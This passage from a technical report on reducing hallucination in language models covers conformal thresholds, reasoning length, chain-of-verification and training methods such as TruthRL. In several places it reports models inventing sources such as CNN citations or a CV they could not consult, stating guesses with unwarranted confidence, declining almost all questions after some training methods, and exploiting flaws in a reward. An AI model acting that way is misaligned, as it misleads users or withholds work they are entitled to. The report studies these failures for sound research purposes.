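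3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Answer a new question only if the confidence is above this threshold.

With 99 held-out questions and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, so at most nine held-out questions have a wrong answer that scores above it. If the new question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the others, so it lands in the top ten at most 10% of the time. The user gets a wrong answer only when it does.

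Conformal factuality applies the same idea to long texts. It scores each held-out text by the highest confidence among its false claims and uses these scores to set a threshold. It then removes from a new text every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the remaining text contains no false claims.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, even a useless one, because it limits errors but not the number of questions left unanswered. The invented model with 1,000 questions would meet a 10% target by giving only its 400 most confident answers, which would mean withholding 240 correct ones. If a model gave wrong answers with complete confidence on more than 10% of questions, the threshold would rise until the system never answered. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, as Ravfogel and colleagues note when applying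 the underlying theorem to nucleus sampling, so a system could meet a 10% target overall and still be wrong far more often on medical questions.

### When the new questions differ

The ranking argument holds only if the held-out and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. If confident wrong answers are more common among the new questions, their scores rank in the top places more than 10% of the time, and the guarantee fails.

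Moon measured the effect of such a change, using a method that also depended on labeled questions but was not conformal. When their confidence was calibrated on TriviaQA, the models answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, whose subjects are often obscure, at a threshold of 0.75. Fewer than three quarters of those answers were right, so the system would have scored higher by never answering. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the system too cautious, though at a threshold of 0.5 it still did better than instructing the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

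Calibration is still worth doing, and it can take few labels. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, using one model's raw confidence led to an average score of −0.89. Calibrating it on 100 labeled TriviaQA questions raised the score to −0.04, 200 raised it to 0.02, and all 2,540 raised it to 0.04. However, half of the test questions also came from TriviaQA. Users of a general assistant can ask about anything, and their questions change over time, so its developers would need to keep labeling new questions to know whether an old threshold still works.

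## Longer reasoning and self-checking before the answer

When a model is unsure, a system can have it write more text before it answers or abstains. This text may be a line of reasoning, or a draft answer followed by questions that test it. Reasoning models reason before answering by default, and developers can usually set how long they do so. Turning reasoning on often brings out facts that a direct answer misses, but making it longer adds few correct answers to closed-book questions and, in several models, adds many false ones.

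### How earlier text changes the answer

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, describe reasoning as two draws from one model. Given a question $x$, the model first samples a reasoning trace $c$, then samples an answer $y$ given both the question and the trace. The overall probability of an answer is therefore an average over traces:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

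When a model reasons before answering, it scores the answer's tokens in the usual way but from a different input, because the text now includes the reasoning. Token-level methods such as DoLa instead change the next-token scores for a given text.

In the Washington example, a direct answer gives Olympia a probability of 0.40. Suppose 70% of traces mention that the state legislature meets in Olympia, which raises its probability to 0.95. The other 30% begin with Seattle's size, which lowers Olympia to 0.10 and raises Seattle to 0.85. Olympia's overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70. But a bad trace raises Seattle's probability so much that a confidence threshold of 0.75 would no longer stop the false answer.

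### Checking a draft with separate questions

Chain-of-thought prompting and self-critique each raised five of the six scores in Sun's tests. But when a model revises its own answer, the draft stays in its context, so a false claim in the draft makes the same claim more likely in the revision.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by hiding the draft during the check:

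1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
4. It rewrites the answer in light of the results.

In the paper's example, a user asks for the names of politicians born in New York City, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates questions about where each of them was born, and answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The final list includes Trump but not the other two.

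The method relies on models answering narrow questions better than broad ones. When the base model LLaMA-65B answered broad questions by listing names, about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports a similar gap inside reasoning traces, where nearly 70% of the hallucinations concerned facts that the model had learned but got wrong in context.

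Hiding the draft helped, and so did an extra step that compared each check with the draft explicitly. These are the results for LLaMA-65B's biographies:

| Method | FActScore | Facts per biography |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Checks written with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Checks in separate prompts | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Separate prompts and explicit comparison | 71.4 | 12.3 |

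Multiplying the two columns gives a rough count of true and false facts. The full method cut false facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and true ones only from 9.3 to 8.8. The lists of people born in a given city lost a larger share of correct answers. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. For the checks, open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because the model tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained.

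A short question contains less information for this method to use. Checking "Seattle" by asking for the capital of Washington only repeats the original question. The model would need to ask a different question, such as where the state legislature meets.

### More reasoning on closed-book questions

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without search on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what ordinary users want to know, and all 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES questions often require combining facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died. Depending on the model, they lengthened the reasoning with an effort setting, with a token budget, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

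More reasoning barely changed accuracy for most models. At higher effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, with almost no change in accuracy on any benchmark. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budgets had often cut their reasoning off. Doubling the 1,024-token budget brought no further gain.

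Hallucination rates changed much more. These are the changes on SimpleQA with longer reasoning:

| Model | Change in hallucination rate |
| --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | over +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | over −12 points |

Most models were instructed to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini was not, because with that instruction it declined more than 80% of the questions. Its hallucination rate rose even without the instruction, so the instruction alone cannot explain the pattern.

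### Why the number of false answers changed

If accuracy stays level, any rise in the hallucination rate must be matched by an equal fall in the abstention rate. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by looking at individual questions that a model answered falsely at one level of reasoning but not at the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5% replaced correct answers.

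Abstention also explains most of the improvements. When Grok-3 mini reasoned for longer, 93% of the errors that disappeared on SimpleQA became abstentions, and only 7% became correct answers. Longer reasoning thus changed how readily these models answered much more than it changed what they got right. Zhao and colleagues leave open why it makes some models answer more often and others abstain more often.

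Using the extra computation for separate attempts had a more consistent effect. When the researchers sampled 15 reasoning traces and took a majority vote, the hallucination rate fell in all five models tested, including by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of the reduction again came from abstention. On SimpleQA, 74% of the errors that GPT-5 mini avoided became "I don't know".

### Invented support for a guess

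The reasoning traces suggest how a model goes from being unsure to giving a wrong answer confidently. One SimpleQA question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research (the correct answer is 1993). At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered a few years after 2010, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer.

At high effort it first suggested 2008 and 2004, then wrote that the award came "maybe in 2005". It later cited Mylopoulos's CV, which it could not consult, and a list it claimed to remember reading on the AAAI website. By the end it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005. It had also written that the fellowships began in 2001, which would rule out the right answer. With 512 tokens of reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly cited CNN and *The New York Times* as agreeing that a 2006 bail bond was $2 million, though it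 had no search tool. The correct amount was $3,000.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appear 17% of the way through the trace at high effort, instead of 46%. This is weak evidence because the high-effort traces are more than eight times as long. If the traces with wrong answers grew by about that much, the wrong answer came after roughly three times as many tokens. Wrong answers also recur more often in the longer traces, frequently with new invented details, which is stronger evidence.

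### The same model with a search tool

Extra reasoning has a different effect when the model can use it to gather new evidence. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose answers are hard to find and require several clues. When the model had a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. The model answered slightly more questions, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 71% to 87%.

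Without search, accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the hallucination rate rose by over 10 points. The model could write at length about a guess in both settings, but only search could bring in outside text that contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what reasoning can achieve without outside information, which a later section discusses.

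### Switching reasoning on

None of this means that models should answer at once. Zhao and colleagues also compared models with reasoning off, or at a minimal setting, and with a modest amount of it. The figures are percentages, from off to on:

| Model | SimpleQA, accuracy | SimpleQA, hallucination rate | FRAMES, accuracy | FRAMES, hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
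| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 |

GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled when it used an average of 477 reasoning tokens. Its F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct, rose from about 28% to 53%. After a further tenfold increase in reasoning length, the F-score was about 52%.

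All four models gained more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA. For the Pink Floyd question, a model may know both the year of Picasso's death and the date of the album. Writing down the year first lets it handle the two parts separately, and each is easier than the whole question. Part of GPT-5's 50-point gain came from attempting more questions, since it had declined 75% of the FRAMES questions at the minimal setting.

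By contrast, reasoning did not improve Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SimpleQA, probably because such a small model lacks most of the facts, but it led the model to decline far more questions.

### Recovering facts that the model stores

Reasoning can also help with a single fact, though the reason is less obvious because there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, measuring coverage with up to 100 samples per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both question sets, nearly doubling it in some cases. The gain was no larger on questions that needed several steps, so better recall seems to explain most of it.

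Part of the benefit comes from computation alone, because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for real reasoning. A single repetition helped less than many. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that accuracy stayed flat as traces got longer.

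The content of the reasoning trace also helps. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered directly, it named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the tenth king from the list, switched reasoning off and supplied the rest of the list as context. The model again answered Birendra. When they instead supplied meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

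Calderon and colleagues began by establishing which facts a model stores. In models built for reasoning, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it did not appear to store. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall rose by 20 points for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for facts from popular ones. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

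The results of these two studies are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues. The two studies turn reasoning on and count correct answers, while Zhao and colleagues' main experiments lengthen reasoning that is already on and also count abstentions. A method can help a model recall more facts and still produce more false answers if it also makes the model attempt questions it should decline.

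Recalling an answer through related facts is also risky, because the model may invent those facts. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a web search tool and had it check every fact in its own earlier traces. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, against 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but the difference remained when they compared traces for the same question. Choosing only traces with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but this selection relied on web search, so the gain does not come from the model's own knowledge alone.

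### Effort settings in newer models

In most tests from 2026, the top effort settings added little. On a recall benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly at maximum effort and 67% at the "xhigh" setting. In an earlier ranking by the firm, GPT-5.5 scored 57% at xhigh and 56% at high. On the benchmark's main index, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh.

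*HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a small artificial world, so it does not test recall of real facts. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate there stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% with maximum reasoning, and its rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

More reasoning does not always make a model more likely to answer, though. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, such as a holiday named the Octave of Florian, and counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination. Averaged over four kinds of question about invented terms, gpt-oss-20b's hallucination rate fell from 47% at low effort to 29% at medium. The same model's rate rose by 25 points on SimpleQA. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues had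 told it to answer only when sure, so it was already declining many questions at low effort. Unfinished replies may also have affected the *PhantomBench* result, because Jung and Gonen counted only runs that reached a final answer, and many runs at medium effort hit the length limit.

Jung and Gonen also found that the reasoning models they tested hallucinated more than most of the others. But those models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning was the cause. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions establishing that a change that improved a model's reasoning also made it less reliable on facts.

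## Training remedies compared with inference-time remedies

Instead of changing how a model's answers are selected, developers can train the model to give true answers more often, or to decline when it is unsure. In studies that allow a comparison, training usually reduced false claims more than the token-level methods did, without adding computation to each answer. But training requires access to the model's parameters, and the wrong training signal makes a model hallucinate more.

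### Training as reweighting

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because otherwise the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, give the usual objective, which for a question $x$ is to maximize the average of

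$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

over the answers $y$ that the new model gives. Here $r$ is the reward, $p_0$ the original model, $p$ the new one, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

The best possible new model is

$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

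where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $p$ from $p^*$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $p$, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $p$ equals $p^*$.

Training of this kind therefore reweights answers that the original model could already give. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. Suppose Olympia earns a reward of 1 in the Washington example and the other cities earn 0. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies Olympia's probability of 0.40 by $e$, or about 2.72. After rescaling, Olympia has a probability of 0.64, Seattle 0.27 and Tacoma 0.09.

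The formula covers a single question with a known reward. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so developers train it on questions they can grade and rely on the change carrying over to questions they can't.

### Best-of-N makes a similar shift

Best-of-N sampling makes nearly the same change without touching the parameters. With two samples and a perfect scorer, the answer is Olympia 64% of the time, as it was after training with $\beta$ = 1. The table shows how far best-of-N moves the answers from the original distribution, if ties go to a random winner:

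| Samples | Chance of Olympia | $\beta$ that gives the same result | KL divergence | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | no reward | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.92 | 2.05 |

The bound in the last column is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To derive the formula above, let $u$ be the fraction of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. If no two answers tie, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-N returns gives exactly the formula. When answers tie, as in the Washington example, the divergence is smaller.

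The bound on divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$, so large shifts require many samples. With 1,000 samples, the divergence can be at most 5.9. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1%, those samples include it only 63% of the time. If training had made that answer the most likely one, the model would give it on the first attempt.

The two methods differ more when scores take many values. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so doubling every score does not change which answer it selects. In training, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

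### Both kinds of remedy on the same models

Tian and colleagues tested training, DoLa and steering side by side in 2023, on versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. They built their training data without human labels:

1. Sample ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split every text into separate claims.
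3. Score the text by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, as judged by a small fact-checking model.
4. Compare every two texts written for the same prompt, and label the one with the higher score as preferred.

Ten biographies give 45 pairs, so each of the two tasks had about 13,000 pairs before ties. The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for $p^*$ in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives $\beta \log (p/p_0)$ plus a constant, so a preference between two texts can train the model directly, without a separate reward model. For a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, the loss is

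$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the new model raises the preferred text's probability relative to the rejected one's. Contrastive decoding uses the same kind of log-ratio between two models, but computes it for each token while writing.

The table gives the Llama-2 results, with claims counted per answer. The starting model had already learned the format of the two tasks.

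| Method | Biographies, true / false claims | Share true | Medical, true / false claims | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DoLa | 13.4 / 5.8 | 69.6% | 9.7 / 4.4 | 69.0% |
| Steering | 18.5 / 5.8 | 76.0% | 11.0 / 4.1 | 73.0% |
| Factuality tuning | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Factuality tuning and DoLa | 16.2 / 2.7 | 86.5% | 12.6 / 3.4 | 79.4% |

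Factuality tuning gained 19 points on biographies, while steering gained 6 and DoLa gained none. The tuned model also wrote more true claims than the starting model, so its gain did not come from writing less.

Adding DoLa to the tuned Llama-2 helped slightly on medical questions and hurt on biographies. With the tuned Llama-1, it raised the share of true claims from 81.2% to 86.4% for biographies and from 70.7% to 76.7% for medical answers. A decoding method can therefore still make a model's answers more truthful after training.

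The gap between the two kinds of remedy also varied by task for Llama-1. DoLa alone raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 56.8% to 75.4%, not far below the tuned model's 81.2%, but lowered the share in its medical answers from 63.0% to 57.6%.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward tuning, because the same kind of score was used to label the training pairs and to grade the results. The steering probes also used these labels, though DoLa did not. But human evaluators confirmed the improvement, judging 58% of the claims in Llama-1's biographies correct before tuning and 85% after it. For its medical answers, the share rose from 66% to 84%. The test sets covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions, and the results have no confidence intervals, so the three-point drop from adding DoLa to the tuned Llama-2 may be due to chance.

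### A reward that leaves room for "I don't know"

For short questions, a developer can reward abstention directly. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

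Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Here is the advantage of abstaining in three invented groups of four answers:

| Group | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
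| 3 correct, 1 abstention | −1.73 | −1.73 |

Under a two-valued reward, abstaining never has a positive advantage. If the model doesn't know the answer, all four replies earn −1 and it learns nothing. If even one reply is right, training discourages abstention as much as error. Abstention fell almost to zero in the experiments with this reward. A three-valued reward encourages abstention when the model's answers are mostly wrong and discourages it when they are mostly right.

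Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the CRAG question set and tested it on CRAG and three others. These are the averages when the model answered without supporting documents. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Method | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate | Correct among attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 15% | 38% |
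| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 47% | 37% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 49% | 60% |

R-Tuning, an earlier method, fine-tunes a model on data in which the questions it cannot answer are relabeled "I don't know." It abstained almost as often as TruthRL, but its remaining answers were no more reliable than the original model's, because it withheld right and wrong answers in about equal proportion. TruthRL removed 61% of the wrong answers and only about 3% of the right ones.

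Accuracy held up less well in the second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where TruthRL cut hallucination from 61.4% to 12.9% but accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. The benefit was smaller in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose average hallucination rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0% while accuracy stayed at about 51%.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. When the 8-billion-parameter model had documents to consult, DPO lowered its hallucination rate only from 54.1% to 51.1%, while TruthRL, which uses GRPO, lowered it to 18.8%. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas GRPO samples new ones as the model changes. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs of answers brought the rate down to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%.

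### How training can increase hallucination

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model a question and trains it to reproduce the reference answer. If the question asks for a private citizen's birthday that the model has never seen, memorizing the date doesn't help with any other question. The model is most likely to carry over the habit of answering birthday questions with a date. Wei, Yang and colleagues think this explains why fine-tuning on CRAG raised the average hallucination rate by 22 points.

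Fine-tuning on CRAG raised the model's average hallucination rate on the question sets from 53.1% to 75.2%. The increase probably reflects lost reasoning as well as training on unfamiliar facts. The original model reasoned step by step before it answered. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 83.0% to 16.3%, which suggests that it had stopped reasoning or lost much of the ability. Another variant, trained on reasoning traces that the model had written itself, scored 79.5% in mathematics and had an average hallucination rate of 56.8%.

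Training with a two-valued reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but it also raised hallucination by 10.2 points because the model now answered every question. Kalai and colleagues had predicted this harm from the way benchmarks reward guessing.

Training that suppresses abstention can also make inference-time methods less useful. On CRAG, taking a majority vote over more samples steadily reduced the original model's hallucination rate and raised both its accuracy and its abstention rate. This works because "I don't know" counts as an answer in the vote, so if three of ten replies decline and the other seven each name a different person, the system abstains. After ordinary fine-tuning or training with a two-valued reward, the model almost never declined, so scattered guesses no longer led to an abstention. With many samples, these models could hallucinate more than the original.

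### Choosing the reward for abstaining

The reward for abstaining sets a confidence threshold above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, as the penalty for wrong answers does in selective answering. If the rewards are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and $a$ for abstaining, the threshold is $(1+a)/2$. TruthRL sets $a$ to 0, so its threshold is 50%.

Jha and colleagues varied this reward for two small models on multiple-choice medical questions:

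| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should answer either everything or nothing. Granite was right 46.8% of the time before training, so always answering would score about −0.06 per question, and always abstaining would be better whenever the reward for abstaining is above that. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time and would score 0.35 by always answering, which is better than always abstaining even at a reward of 0.3. This may explain why Granite swung from one extreme to the other, though the test had only about 100 questions.

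Wei, Yang and colleagues saw a more gradual change in Llama-3.1-8B with documents. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 and then 0.5 increased abstention on CRAG from 15% to 24% and then 34%, and reduced hallucination from 27% to 19% and then 16%.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does occasionally. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite chose "I don't know" just 0.03% of the time even when the prompt offered it, and never after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on medical questions, replacing the answers to a random 30% with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and correct ones from 46% to 35%.

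A good training reward can fail if the grader is poor. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined to answer almost every question. Its hallucination rate on CRAG was 3.6%, but the published scores imply that its accuracy was zero.

### Training the benefits of sampling into a model

Some training methods use repeated sampling to produce the training signal, so that the finished model needs only one sample. Huang and colleagues note that developers of frontier models widely use best-of-N and similar algorithms this way late in training.

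Tian and colleagues tried a version that needs no reference documents. GPT-3.5 turns each claim in a text into a question, and Llama-1 answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group, and the text's score is the average over its claims. The questions must be precise, because a vague one can lower a claim's score even when the model has learned the fact. For example, "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could split the answers between the cello and basketball.

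With Llama-2, this version raised the share of true claims in biographies from 70.1% to 84.6%, compared with 89.5% for tuning based on Wikipedia. False claims fell from 5.2 to 2.1 per biography, and true ones from 12.2 to 11.3. On medical questions the share of true claims rose from 63.5% to 70.4%, slightly less than with steering.

The score measures how consistently the model answers the question, regardless of which answer the text gave. In the Washington example, a text that names Seattle and a text that names Olympia would both score 0.45, because Seattle is the model's most common answer in both cases. Training on this signal would teach the model to write about subjects on which its answers agree, rather than to prefer Olympia. A misconception that the model repeats 90% of the time would score 0.90, so training would encourage the model to mention the subject.

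Sampling can also show which questions to decline. Wei, Yang and colleagues prepared the data for R-Tuning by sampling 256 answers per question and relabeling a question as "I don't know" if every answer was wrong. When they added the same information to TruthRL's three-valued reward, the average score (accuracy minus hallucination rate, with documents) fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that labels made before training go out of date as the model learns.

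### Costs, access and side effects

Training takes a lot of compute up front but adds none to each answer, while sampling needs little preparation but uses extra compute on every question. Suppose a training run uses as much compute as generating two million answers. Best-of-5 generates four extra answers per question, so training uses less compute overall after 500,000 questions, or sooner if scoring the samples is counted. A company with millions of users reaches that point quickly, but a researcher with a few thousand questions uses less compute by sampling.

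| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra cost per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoLa | Parameters and hidden states | Choice of layers | 1–8% more time per token |
| Steering | Parameters and hidden states | A few hundred labeled examples | Almost none |
| Majority vote | Text of the answers | None | One full answer per extra sample |
| Best-of-N | Text of the answers, and a scorer | A reliable scorer | Extra answers, plus scoring |
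| Factuality tuning, TruthRL | Parameters | Training data, a grader and a training run | None |

Jha and colleagues trained small adapters for about 24 hours per run, while Wei, Yang and colleagues updated all the parameters of their models on eight H100 GPUs and searched over many settings. Automatic grading keeps the cost of labels down. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes per biography, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

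A user can turn off a decoding method or change its threshold for each request. A developer can undo training by restoring the model's old parameters, but a trained model has one built-in balance between answering and abstaining. If a medical service and a trivia game need different thresholds, they need either two trained versions or a threshold applied outside the model.

Training can also change behavior unintentionally. GPT-4 rated Llama-1's answers as less conversational after factuality tuning in 77.5% of 40 cases, and some of the tuned model's biographies no longer told events in their natural order. After R-Tuning on CRAG, a model declined to answer 91% of grade-school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83% of them. With TruthRL instead, the model solved 84.6%. Decoding methods also have side effects, such as DoLa's tendency to repeat sentences, but these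 disappear when the user turns the method off.

### What the leading laboratories report

Recent figures from the laboratories show large differences between models, but they don't separate the effects of training from those of longer reasoning or other changes at inference. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, then changed them back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and model versions, which is a large uncertainty for a rate as low as 4.2%.

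OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. The test measures whether a reply contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI expects error rates on this test to be much higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also exaggerate a new model's improvement over older ones, because the test consists of conversations in which older models are known to have failed. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the card does not give the number of test items.

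The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, which suggests that much of it came from the model itself. But these rates are not comparable with those on closed-book tests such as SimpleQA.

A single rate, such as accuracy, can mislead. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on Artificial Analysis's recall benchmark but 15th on a measure of how well models avoid wrong answers when they could decline.

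In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Training had not fully eliminated this problem, and an external check might have detected the uncertainty.

### The comparison that is still needed

Tian and colleagues' comparison used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Sun's later tests on newer models compared decoding methods with one another. The main TruthRL results compare trained models with a prompted model, each giving a single greedy answer. They don't show how the original model would have done with majority voting or a confidence threshold at the same abstention rate.

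Such a test would show whether training with TruthRL achieves anything that a good external check could not. A detector attached to the untrained Llama-3.1-8B would have to block 61% of the model's wrong answers and only about 3% of its right ones to match TruthRL on the four question sets. A threshold on the model's own output probabilities would probably not achieve this, because Wei, Yang and colleagues found many hallucinations at every level of confidence before training. A probe like those Obeso and colleagues built might come closer, but they tested theirs on different questions.

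## What no way of selecting answers can supply

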